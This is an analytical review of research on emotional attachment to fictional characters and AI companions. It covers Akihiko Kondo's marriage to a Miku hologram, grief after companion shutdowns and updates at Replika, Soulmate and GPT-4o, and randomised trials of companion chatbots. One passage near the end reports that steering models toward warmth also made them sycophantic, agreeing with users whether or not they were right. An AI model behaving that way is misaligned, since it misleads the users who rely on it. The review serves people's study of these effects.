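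Later reports introduced two errors. Hegarty's *Why I 'married' a cartoon character* dates the start of the scheme to 2018, and Air Mail describes the certificates as going to people who had bought the device. The company had made only 339 units of the first model, and the second didn't start shipping until October 2018, so most of the 3,700 people probably never owned a Gatebox. Filling in a form also takes little commitment, and some people will have done it for fun, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many people had a lasting bond with a character.

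The scheme was short-lived, but others followed. A 2022 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes Yasuaki Watanabe, who set up a small business registering such marriages and issued about 100 certificates in a year, including one for himself and an anime heroine. Watanabe was divorced and found the new relationship easier because it made no demands on his time, though he missed being touched.

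The same article describes Kina Horikawa, a 23-year-old woman who left her boyfriend because he became jealous of her fictional husband, a character from a mobile game. This looks like displacement, though Horikawa also went on double dates with friends who had fictional partners. Agnès Giard, who researches these marriages, told the newspaper that women gain a community through them and don't become more isolated.

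### Kondo before the device

Kondo, a school administrator in Tokyo, told Hegarty that he had been bullied at school for being an otaku, and again at work around 2007. Two women at the primary school where he worked ignored his greetings, called him names within earshot and shouted at him in front of pupils. He stopped working and stayed in his room for almost two years.

During this period he discovered Miku. He says her songs and videos made him feel emotions again and that the relationship helped him return to work. In Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), he adds that he joined online fan communities and no longer felt alone. Miku's music may well have helped him, but the other fans, the passage of time and getting away from the two colleagues may well have helped too. The device can't have caused this recovery, because he didn't own one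 until about ten years after he fell in love with Miku.

His history fits the compensation hypothesis only partly. When Hegarty asked why he had never felt attracted to real women, he said he wasn't popular with them. But he also says he first fell in love with an anime character at 11, long before the bullying at work. Rejection may have strengthened a preference he already had.

### The wedding and daily life

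Kondo began living with the Miku version of Gatebox in March 2018 and later proposed to it. The hologram replied with a line asking him to cherish her. He told Jozuka (2018), in *Beyond Dimensions*, that he knew the company had programmed the answer but "was still really happy". Karhulahti and Välisalo found that people on fictophilia forums also had feelings for characters they knew were not real, but Kondo's character could reply a little.

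The ceremony took place on 4 November 2018. SoraNews24's *35-year-old otaku throws US$17,700 wedding ceremony in Tokyo* (2018) reproduces Kondo's posts about it from that day, so the 11 December date in Orato's translated account is wrong. A plush doll represented the bride. There were 39 guests, a number that can be read as "mi-ku" in Japanese. His mother and sister refused to come. The wedding cost a little over ¥2 million, and he recovered about 40% of that in gifts.

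The hologram woke him in the morning and told him when it was time for bed. When he told it he was on his way home from work, it turned on the lights. He could tell Miku he loved her and get a response, but not much more. "I have to use some imagination in between," he told Hegarty. Jozuka also mentions glitches and occasional breakdowns.

A week after the wedding, Kondo posted that he felt more motivated at work and in daily life. He had owned the device for about eight months by then, so the wedding is a more likely explanation than the device. A week is also too short to tell whether the change lasted.

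### The end of the Miku service

In December 2019 the company announced that the first model would stop working at noon on 31 March 2020, because its hardware was incompatible with later improvements. Owners could exchange it for the newer model for free until 31 May, according to SoraNews24's *Otaku in Japan in danger of losing their virtual anime girl wives* (2019). Air Mail says Miku would disappear at the end of May, apparently confusing the two deadlines. The New York Times places the announcement during the pandemic, but only the shutdown happened then.

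The exchange didn't help Kondo much, because Hikari would replace Miku. On the last day he said goodbye and went to work, and that evening he found the words "network error" where Miku had been. He told Orato that he was lonely again "for a few days" and wrote a tearful farewell on a blog. He then came to feel that Miku "wasn't inside the device" but in his own mind.

According to the New York Times, Kondo took a life-size Miku doll to a symposium at Kyoto University in 2019. The doll was therefore part of the relationship before the hologram stopped working, which may have made the loss easier to bear. Orato's introduction, however, gives the impression that he bought the doll because of the shutdown.

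*Japan: Man married to fictional character fights for rights* (Ryall, 2023) reports that by 2023 he was having breakfast with the doll, calling out "I'm home" to it after work and taking it on dates in a wheelchair. The doll never answered, and he still hoped for a Miku who could. In 2022 he had told the New York Times that he might one day be reunited with a talking Miku, perhaps as an android.

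### Advocacy and the 2024 statement

Kondo's marriage made him a spokesman for people who love fictional characters. Hundreds have asked him for advice, and in 2021 he began studying law at a university. In 2023 he founded an association for fictosexual people, which had four members when Ryall interviewed him. He has received death threats, and a senior colleague told him to stop talking to the press. Apart from the loss of the hologram, most of the harm he describes came from other people's reactions, which fits the prediction about stigma.

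In November 2024 he caused an uproar with a series of posts on X. He wrote that many people had objected to his wedding, to his going to university while employed and to his attempt to take his doll to Tokyo Disneyland. He said he had tried these things because none of them was illegal. Automaton West's *Guy who married Hatsune Miku gives deeper insight* (2024) first reported that he hadn't married out of love, then corrected this to "solely for love". The headline of PC Gamer's *Man wed to digital icon Hatsune Miku in real life causes uproar* claimed that he had mostly married her because he could, which goes further than the posts justify.

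The correction is fair. The legality of a wedding explains why he felt free to hold one, but hardly why he wanted to. Years earlier, he had told Hegarty that he held it to prove his love and to support young otaku who felt the same way. The wedding was therefore partly a public statement from the start, so its size is weak evidence of how strong his attachment was. The ten years before it and the routines he kept up after the shutdown are better evidence.

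### What one case can establish

Kondo's case shows that a bond with a character can begin long before an interactive product exists and continue after the product stops working. A person with such a bond can also report benefits from it and have a job, friends and a public role, so these bonds don't always lead to isolation.

Kondo's case can't show how common such an outcome is. Reporters sought him out because he was unusual, and he wanted the publicity. An owner who got bored and stopped using the device would not have made the news, and one who became more withdrawn would have had little reason to give interviews. The case also can't show what caused Kondo's recovery or what would have happened without Miku.

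His public role might also help explain why the bond lasted. He had married in front of the press, and hundreds of strangers had asked him for support, so he would have been embarrassed to lose interest when the machine was switched off, a pressure that private owners did not face.

### Language models and newer companions in Japan

In March 2023 Gatebox demonstrated a version of Hikari connected to ChatGPT. unwire.hk (2023) reports that Takechi said users could now talk to her without limit and that she kept her personality "to a certain extent". That qualification matters because a general language model can easily say things that are out of character. The following year the company also applied AI characters to selling. Notebookcheck reports that it developed one for restaurants that watches how much beer is left in a glass and suggests another drink.

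The company began advance sales of Gatebox3 on 29 April 2026 and took ¥45 million in 24 hours, according to the press release reproduced in Washinmura's *Character Summoning Display "Gatebox3" Achieves 45 Million Yen in 24 Hours* (2026). The device again includes Hikari, described as an "AI partner" and "healing bride". Owners can also import a 3D model of a favourite character and choose its personality and voice. hifi.fan's *Next generation Gatebox3 hologram display model revealed* lists Gemini and Grok among the AI systems the device can use.

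Other companies sell cheaper or less romantic companions. LOOI is a small robot that uses ChatGPT and turns a smartphone into what Washinmura's *Next-Generation AI Robot 'LOOI' with Emotional Intelligence Launches Pre-sales on Makuake!* (2026) calls an "emotional companion". Washinmura's *"It's AI, but not AI." Plush toy 'XiaoPA'* (2026) describes a soft toy that converses in the same way. In October 2026 the comics app LINE Manga introduced AI chats with characters whose authors had agreed to it, according to Zotomayor's *Japanese manga platform LINE Manga launches AI character chats and fan fiction* (2026).

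The start-up SpiralAI has tried to make such characters more consistent. It built a language model, Geppetto2, that is supposed to keep strictly to a character's fictional background, according to Automaton West's *Koei Tecmo partners and invests in AI startup*.

Sales figures show that people want these products, but not how the products affect them. Outcome data are scarce and don't cover attachment. For example, slides by ユカイ工学 (2024), which makes the family robot BOCCO emo, cite a figure of 83% for improvement in medication errors from the company's own trial. A robot that reminds people to take their pills may be very useful without reducing their loneliness.

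### Whether attachment rests on the character or the software

Kondo's case suggests that attachment to a companion may depend more on the character than on the software behind it. If so, users should stay attached when a company replaces the underlying model, as long as the character remains recognisable, and some should stay attached even after the conversations end. This prediction is most plausible for characters who also appear outside the product, such as a manga hero on LINE Manga or a favourite character imported into Gatebox3.

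Even Kondo distinguished between versions of Miku, telling AFP that he loved the "whole concept" of her but had married "the Miku of my house". The shutdown took away her voice and responses, which he missed, but he still had the songs, the dolls, the other fans and ten years of imagining her. The device had also contributed fairly little to her personality, since its replies were few and scripted.

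A companion that began as a chatbot may have none of this to fall back on. Metropolis Japan's *Woman Marries ChatGPT AI Character After He Proposed* (2026) describes Yurina Noguchi's symbolic wedding to Klaus, a ChatGPT persona that had proposed to her. Kondo, by contrast, had to propose to Miku. If a companion's humour, opinions and way of showing affection exist only in its conversations, changing the software can change the character. The user could give the old messages to another system to imitate, but might feel that the result was an impostor.

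Researchers could test this by recruiting people attached to either an established character or one created in chat. They could then change the underlying model for a random half of each group, keeping the name, face, voice and stored memories the same. If attachment depends on the character, the change should weaken it only slightly among users of established characters. A larger drop in attachment among users of characters created in chat would suggest that Kondo's experience is a poor guide to theirs.

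## When a character or companion is taken away

Attachments often end because a series finishes, a performer retires or a company changes its software, and the attached person has no say. Media psychologists call the loss of a media figure a parasocial break-up. They have mainly found that people with stronger bonds feel more distress when those bonds end. Several decisions by AI companies since 2023 let researchers check whether this also holds for companion AI.

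### Parasocial break-ups

In *Parasocial breakups*, Cohen (2003) adapted a scale for romantic break-ups into a questionnaire about how television viewers would expect to react to losing a favourite character. In three samples, women had stronger bonds with characters than men did but did not expect to react differently to losing them. Teenagers expected to be more upset than adults did.

In 2004 Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults similar questions and also measured their attachment style, or how they usually relate to people close to them. Those with stronger bonds to a character expected more distress. People with an anxious style, who want a lot of closeness and worry about being abandoned, expected the most. Cohen thought these reactions resembled the way people react when ordinary relationships end. But people often misjudge how they will feel, and someone who fears abandonment may expect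 to be miserable after any loss.

*When good friends say goodbye* (Eyal and Cohen, 2006) surveyed 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with their favourite character was the best predictor of distress. Loneliness also predicted distress, although it barely predicts who becomes attached to characters. Lonely viewers may be no more attached than others but have fewer people to turn to when a character goes.

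Temporary losses can hurt too. Scientific American's *Loss of TV Friends Can Cause Distress* describes a survey of more than 400 American students in spring 2008, when a writers' strike had stopped new episodes. Those who watched for companionship were the most distressed. *Farewell on screen* (Möri, 2024) adds the "uncertain breakup", in which viewers don't know whether a character will return.

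It's harder to say how this distress compares with losing a real person. Adam Gerace, who studied the end of *Neighbours*, suggests that fans' grief was similar to that of losing a partner or friend, according to *Fans of long-running TV show experienced grief* (2024). But the *Friends* survey had no comparison group of people who had lost someone. An experiment by Baker and Cohen, which *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* summarises, compared imagined losses of both kinds. Expected grief depended on how close people felt to the person or character, not on whether the relationship was one-sided. Since most people feel closer to their partner than to any sitcom character, the end of a sitcom is presumably much less distressing than a divorce, at least typically.

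### VTubers who retire

A VTuber can leave in two ways. In a "graduation", the agency announces the departure in advance and the performer usually holds a farewell stream. In a "termination", the agency ends the contract immediately. *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* compares an example of each from the agency Hololive. Kiryu Coco graduated in July 2021 after about three weeks' notice. The agency terminated Uruha Rushia's contract in February 2022, and her videos later disappeared from public view.

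The researchers coded 13,655 Reddit posts and comments about the two departures, covering almost three years. Fans described crying, sleepless nights and chest pain, and a few hinted at self-harm. The odds that a message expressed shock were 42% lower for Coco than for Rushia, and the odds of confusion were 64% lower. Disapproval and concern for the performer were also much rarer for Coco.

The paper's figures show 36% higher odds of a sad message for Coco than for Rushia, although its text says Coco's fans were less sad. Sadness faded faster among Coco's fans, and some of them wrote that the farewell had eased the pain. A proper goodbye therefore seems to reduce shock and anger more than sadness. This is uncertain, because the study covers only two performers and Rushia left amid an alleged breach of contract.

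Sadness, shock and confusion faded over time, while loyalty grew. This may reflect who was still posting more than any change in how individual fans felt, since casual viewers had probably lost interest after two years. Many fans coped by rewatching old streams, making tributes and talking to one another. Some looked for the performer's "reincarnation", a new character played by the same person.

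### Replika's 2023 update

Until February 2023, Replika's paying users could flirt and have sexual conversations with their companions. That month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the company then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had been affectionate the day before answered advances with "let's change the subject". In late March, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

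De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so the negative share rose less sharply, from about 25% to 38%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal probably caused it.

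The increase lasted "close to a month", according to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. But the researchers collected posts only until the end of February, 26 days after the removal. Negativity was still high when their data ended, so the study shows only the minimum length of the increase.

Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so many users were reacting at least partly as dissatisfied customers. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

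De Freitas and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between losing a companion and losing a character. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale up to 100, users rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to mourn a favourite game character significantly less than their Replika, but the difference in expected disappointment was not significant. The mourning result fits the idea that responsiveness deepens grief. However, the researchers recruited people from Replika communities, who may never have cared much about a game character. Devoted players of romance games might well have answered differently.

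An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether a change in a companion's manner is enough to cause mourning. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested. Expected mourning averaged 8 in the unchanged group and 51 in the cold group. It fell to 39 if users could go back to the old version, still well above the unchanged group.

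Improving a companion can also distress its users. In another experiment, users imagined that their companion had become capable enough to talk to 8,000 people at once and be in love with 600 of them. They expected to mourn more (40) than users who imagined that theirs had only become better at conversation (21).

### The closure of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023 with about a week's notice. Banks, who disputes the use of "parasocial" for chatbots, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. She then collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown.

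Most respondents described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. Many planned for it with their companions, and most saved their companion's personality so they could recreate it on another service. Syracuse University iSchool reports that a few were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught. We can't tell from the answers what proportion of all Soulmate users grieved, because people who didn't care about the closure had little reason to volunteer.

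The users told Banks that they knew the chatbot wasn't a person but that their feelings about the connection were real. Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person therefore seems to prevent neither attachment nor grief.

### GPT-4o and the #Keep4o protests

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Many people had been using ChatGPT as a companion, though it wasn't sold as one. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. In early 2026 it announced that it would also end developers' access that February (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

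Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts made with the hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user regretted not getting to say goodbye to "Hugh". Another wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes similar posts in Japanese, including one by a user who had cried all morning.

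Counting every protest post as mourning would exaggerate the mourning, because some of the anger was about other things. The study's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and most fitted none of its categories. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and loss. In a larger collection of more than 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about a fifth were mainly about the campaign itself or about users' rights and AI governance.

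Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this and found that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, people may have missed a familiar manner more than warmth in general, much as a kind stranger can be a poor replacement for a friend.

### Thirty disruptions compared

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found and compared 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's companionship with an AI. In 11 cases, a service, character or model disappeared. The others included seven limits on how much users could chat or how much history they could keep, five restrictions on what they could talk about, and four changes to the underlying model. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the 30 cases.

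The researchers scored each event as high or low on four risk factors. They examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about 19 of the events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. Software estimated how many messages expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and how intense the language of grief was. A statistical model projected the earlier trend forward, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for outside events. It estimated any sudden jump at the disruption and any change in the trend afterwards.

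| Risk factor | What counts as high risk | High-risk events (of 30) | Link with the immediate reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something they relied on to keep the relationship going | 22 | Larger rises in suicidal expression, loneliness, stress, depression and emotional intensity |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no practical help, such as chat export or temporary access to the old version | 22 | Larger rises in loneliness and depression, and more negative grief language |
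| Communication deficit | Users get too little information beforehand | 20 | None found |
| Population vulnerability | The change directly affects a vulnerable group, such as children | 9 | None found |

After an average disruption, the odds of a message expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. These changes are small. If 1% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal expression included no change, though the researchers considered a rise much more likely than a fall.

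The strongest reactions followed events that ended part of the relationship. The jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger for these events than for the rest, and the jump for loneliness was 35% larger. The jump for loneliness was 49% larger where companies offered no help with the transition. These estimates are imprecise because they compare only 19 events, few of which were low-risk. For the same reason, the lack of a result for vulnerable groups doesn't show that children cope well.

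More surprisingly, poor communication showed no immediate effect. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, warning users before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached. Forum averages may be too crude to detect this benefit.

Some of the distress faded quickly. At the estimated rate of decline, the average rise in stress would disappear after about 15 days, and the extra loneliness seen when companies gave no help would do so after about ten. But the study found no clear decline in suicidal expression during the two weeks it covered, and emotional intensity tended to grow over time when users had no support.

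The framework can underrate changes of personality. It scores a new model as low risk if users can still reach the companion and do the same things with it. Character.ai's PipSqueak 2 update got a low score even though users complained that characters no longer behaved like themselves. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, an imagined change from warm to cold caused considerable mourning. A company that relied on this score alone could therefore overlook one of the more hurtful effects of an update.

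### How losing a companion differs from a finale

Unlike the user of a companion app that has shut down, someone who misses *Friends* can rewatch it and talk to other people who miss it. Rushia's termination was more like losing an AI companion than most losses of a media figure are, but her fans could still talk to one another.

Writers also usually prepare their audience for an ending. A conversation with an AI companion can go on indefinitely, so when it ends, the reason usually has nothing to do with the relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that the lack of a natural endpoint and the risk of being shut down may each make AI companions harmful. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users.

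A companion can also return with the same name but behave differently. Lai reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Every viewer can see when a soap opera recasts a role, but a companion's user may be the only person able to notice the change, and may wonder whether they caused it.

The Replika update involved rejection as well as loss. A fictional character can die or leave the story but can't turn down a particular viewer, so research on "break-ups" with television characters is of little help in predicting how it feels to be turned down by a companion. Grief over characters may be a fair guide to how users react when an app shuts down, but a poor guide to how they react when the app keeps running and the companion becomes cold.

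An operator can restore an old version of a companion, as Replika and OpenAI both did, while a cancelled series rarely returns unchanged. Users may also be able to rebuild a companion elsewhere. Most of the Soulmate users tried this, but it would not have satisfied the person who thought Rui could exist only in GPT-4o. However, a companion created in chat does not exist outside the software, unlike Akihiko Kondo's Miku.

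### Upset users as evidence

Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to post. Users who weren't upset and switched to another app are largely missing, so posts can show that some users grieve but not how many. People writing for an audience may also exaggerate, particularly when they hope to change a company's mind. But someone in serious trouble may stop posting altogether, so public posts could also miss some of the worst cases.

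A rise in distress after an update may also come from a change in who is posting. Replika's communities received four times as many posts after the removal, and some may have come from unhappy users who had previously kept quiet. *After the lights go out* partly addresses this by following the same Weibo accounts before and after an AI agent's shutdown, though it still relies on public posts.

Automatic classification adds its own errors. Do and colleagues' software was trained to recognise suicidal language using a forum for people in crisis, and a user who writes that a company has killed a companion may use some of the same words without being in danger. Such errors would increase when a companion disappears. The rise in suicidal expression may still be real, but it isn't enough on its own to show a rise in suicide risk.

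### Severity and duration

Research on fictional characters predicts that people will mourn a lost companion, and this prediction has better support than most others drawn from that research. Users grieved when a feature was removed, when a service closed completely and when a model was changed, and they described their grief in written answers to a researcher as well as in public posts. The experiments also show that imagining a change in a companion's behaviour makes users expect to mourn, but they did not test real changes.

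There is less evidence that stronger attachment to a companion brings deeper grief. In another study by De Freitas and colleagues, a perceived change in the companion's identity affected mourning more among users who had invested more. But the researchers measured investment by subscription status, and subscribers also had money to lose.

It's also unclear how often this grief becomes an illness. None of these studies of companions diagnosed anyone or followed users' sleep, work and friendships after a loss. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder. After a death, most people recover without treatment and a minority don't. The same may be true after losing a companion. If so, averages from a forum would hide the people who most need help.

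No one knows how long the grief usually lasts. The GPT-4o data cover nine days, the data on the 19 disruptions two weeks, and the Replika data less than a month. To find out, researchers would have to ask users the same questions about mood, sleep and contact with other people before a closure and again several months later. They could also do this around a planned withdrawal at the end of a trial.

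New Chinese rules against services that encourage emotional dependence made such a study possible in July 2026. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features on the day the rules took effect, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. Researchers could follow both groups to see whether extra time reduces the harm or only delays it, if they accounted for differences between the two apps' users.

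## Randomised trials of companion chatbots

Surveys of fans can't separate the effects of an attachment from the traits of the people who form one. Random assignment solves this problem because the people assigned to talk to a chatbot and those who aren't start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be chance should then come from the chatbot.

Trials have weaknesses too. If people drop out, the remaining groups may no longer be alike, and participants usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot, which can influence their answers. The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with, since the same chatbot could be better than nothing, no better than a crossword and worse than a friend.

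### Momentary relief and lasting loneliness

The research on favourite programmes and characters suggested that a companion might comfort people for an evening without making them less lonely in the long term. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas summarises experiments, run with colleagues, that tested both parts of this idea. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Participants who used the companion every day for a week kept getting this relief, but it didn't build up across sessions.

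Fictional characters seem to relieve loneliness less than companion chatbots do, since writing about a character had no visible effect on loneliness in the experiment by Stein and colleagues. This may be because chatbots reply, but the experiments also used different people and measures.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia looked for a longer-term effect. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks. They designed Sam to act like an ideal supportive friend. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

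Only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot, Sam, were no less lonely than the journal writers, although their negative mood eased. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead researcher, compares the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" in Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, but texting a fellow student still helped.

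The researchers used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why Sam failed. But the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the human partners differed from Sam in several other ways.

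One of those differences complicates the comparison, because the human pairs met face to face for a moment before they started texting, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. Each student was therefore texting an acquaintance they might run into again, and about a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details. This makes the trial a poor test of whether a human's messages comfort people more than a machine's, but more useful to a university deciding whether to pair its new students with each other or give them all a chatbot.

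De Freitas also objects that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that Sam did, and that it could bring up a barbecue a student had mentioned days before.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared a companion chatbot with a non-social activity. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. About 15% dropped out, 12 from the Replika group and 16 from the word-game group.

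The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that covers friendships, family and belonging. They also didn't differ significantly in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people left in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The results therefore make a large benefit or harm unlikely, but not a modest one.

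The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. If they are right, it is evidence against the worry that companion chatbots weaken the motivation to seek company. However, the three questions asked only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and Replika could satisfy all three wishes.

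A few results point the other way. De Freitas, who again co-authored the study, describes a six-week trial in which college students used a companion designed to improve well-being. They became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. This comparison favours the app, because people given an app for their well-being may expect to feel better and say that they do. The app's purpose may also matter, since a companion meant to improve students' lives could behave quite differently from one meant to keep them talking.

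*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from CESifo, an economic research network based in Munich. The experiment followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Replika trial, because an experiment this large can detect changes far too small to detect in a trial of 155 people. For the same reason, a statistically significant result may be too small for the average user to notice.

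The prediction about momentary comfort therefore has fairly good support. The prediction that loneliness won't fall in the long term has some support, but the evidence covers only a few weeks.

### Steering a chatbot towards relationships

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave every participant a chatbot but varied how relationship-seeking its behaviour was. They count joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, revealing more about itself over time and acting invested in the user as relationship-seeking.

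They controlled this behaviour with a technique called steering. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired answers, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the difference. This direction is the steering vector. During a conversation, they added some multiple of it at one layer of the model:

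new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ (lambda) makes the model warmer, a negative λ makes it colder, and zero changes nothing. The further λ is from zero, the stronger the effect. The researchers could instead have written instructions such as "be friendly", but these give less precise control, and a participant can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

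The trial included 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether the person discussed personal matters or debated government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end, and drop-out didn't differ between the groups.

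| Outcome (0 to 100 unless stated) | Warm models compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
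| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more in the twentieth, partly because people enjoyed the warm ones less over time and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. People enjoyed the chatbot most and became most attached to it when the warmth setting, λ, was 0.5, and less so at 1, where some may have found it cloying.

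Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their sadness had grown while their liking had declined. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more fitted this pattern. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, it was about one more in every 11 than among people who debated policy with a cold one.

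"Dependency" is too strong a word for this pattern. The classification was based on the direction of each person's trend, so participants could qualify through small changes, without evidence that they couldn't cut down or that their lives had suffered. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect that loss more than a growing craving. The trial is good evidence that warmth increases attachment, but it doesn't show that warmth causes emotional dependence.

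At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or simply leave. About 44% said goodbye. This is a useful check on the questionnaires, because saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. But the warm models as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because the coldest model also got many. Some people may just have been polite. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other model.

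The results for health are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects of warmth over four weeks. They can't show whether chatting itself affects health, because every group in the trial chatted. To test this, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. Compared with them, people who had discussed personal matters for a month had no better emotional health, while those who had debated policy did slightly better (0.09 standard deviations). The researchers didn't randomly divide people between the two studies, so this comparison is much weaker evidence. The small gain in the policy group also fits poorly with their summary, which states that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit.

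Within the trial, where assignment was random, discussing personal matters left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than debating policy did. The difference is tiny, but it is surprising that confiding in a chatbot every day did people no more good than arguing with it.

Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory mostly had no effect on their enjoyment, attachment or health. A month may be too short for a shared past to matter. Warm models also seemed to remember people even when they didn't, so warmth may have given participants some of the feeling of being remembered.

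The steering probably changed more than warmth. In tests before the trial, raising λ also made the model more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. Its score for this sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects in the table may therefore come from sycophancy, which a company could reduce without making its chatbot cold.

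### Assigned conditions and chosen hours

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

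None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The trial found no significant difference in dependence between people who used an engaging voice and those who used plain text, or in loneliness between those assigned personal conversations and those assigned impersonal ones.

Guingrich and Graziano also summarise the study's finding that participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The correlations were small. More importantly, the researchers required only five minutes of conversation and let participants decide how much longer to talk. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, but lonely people may also have had more time and reason to talk. Although this result comes from a randomised trial, it can't rule out such explanations any better than a survey of fans can.

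Across all the groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without it.

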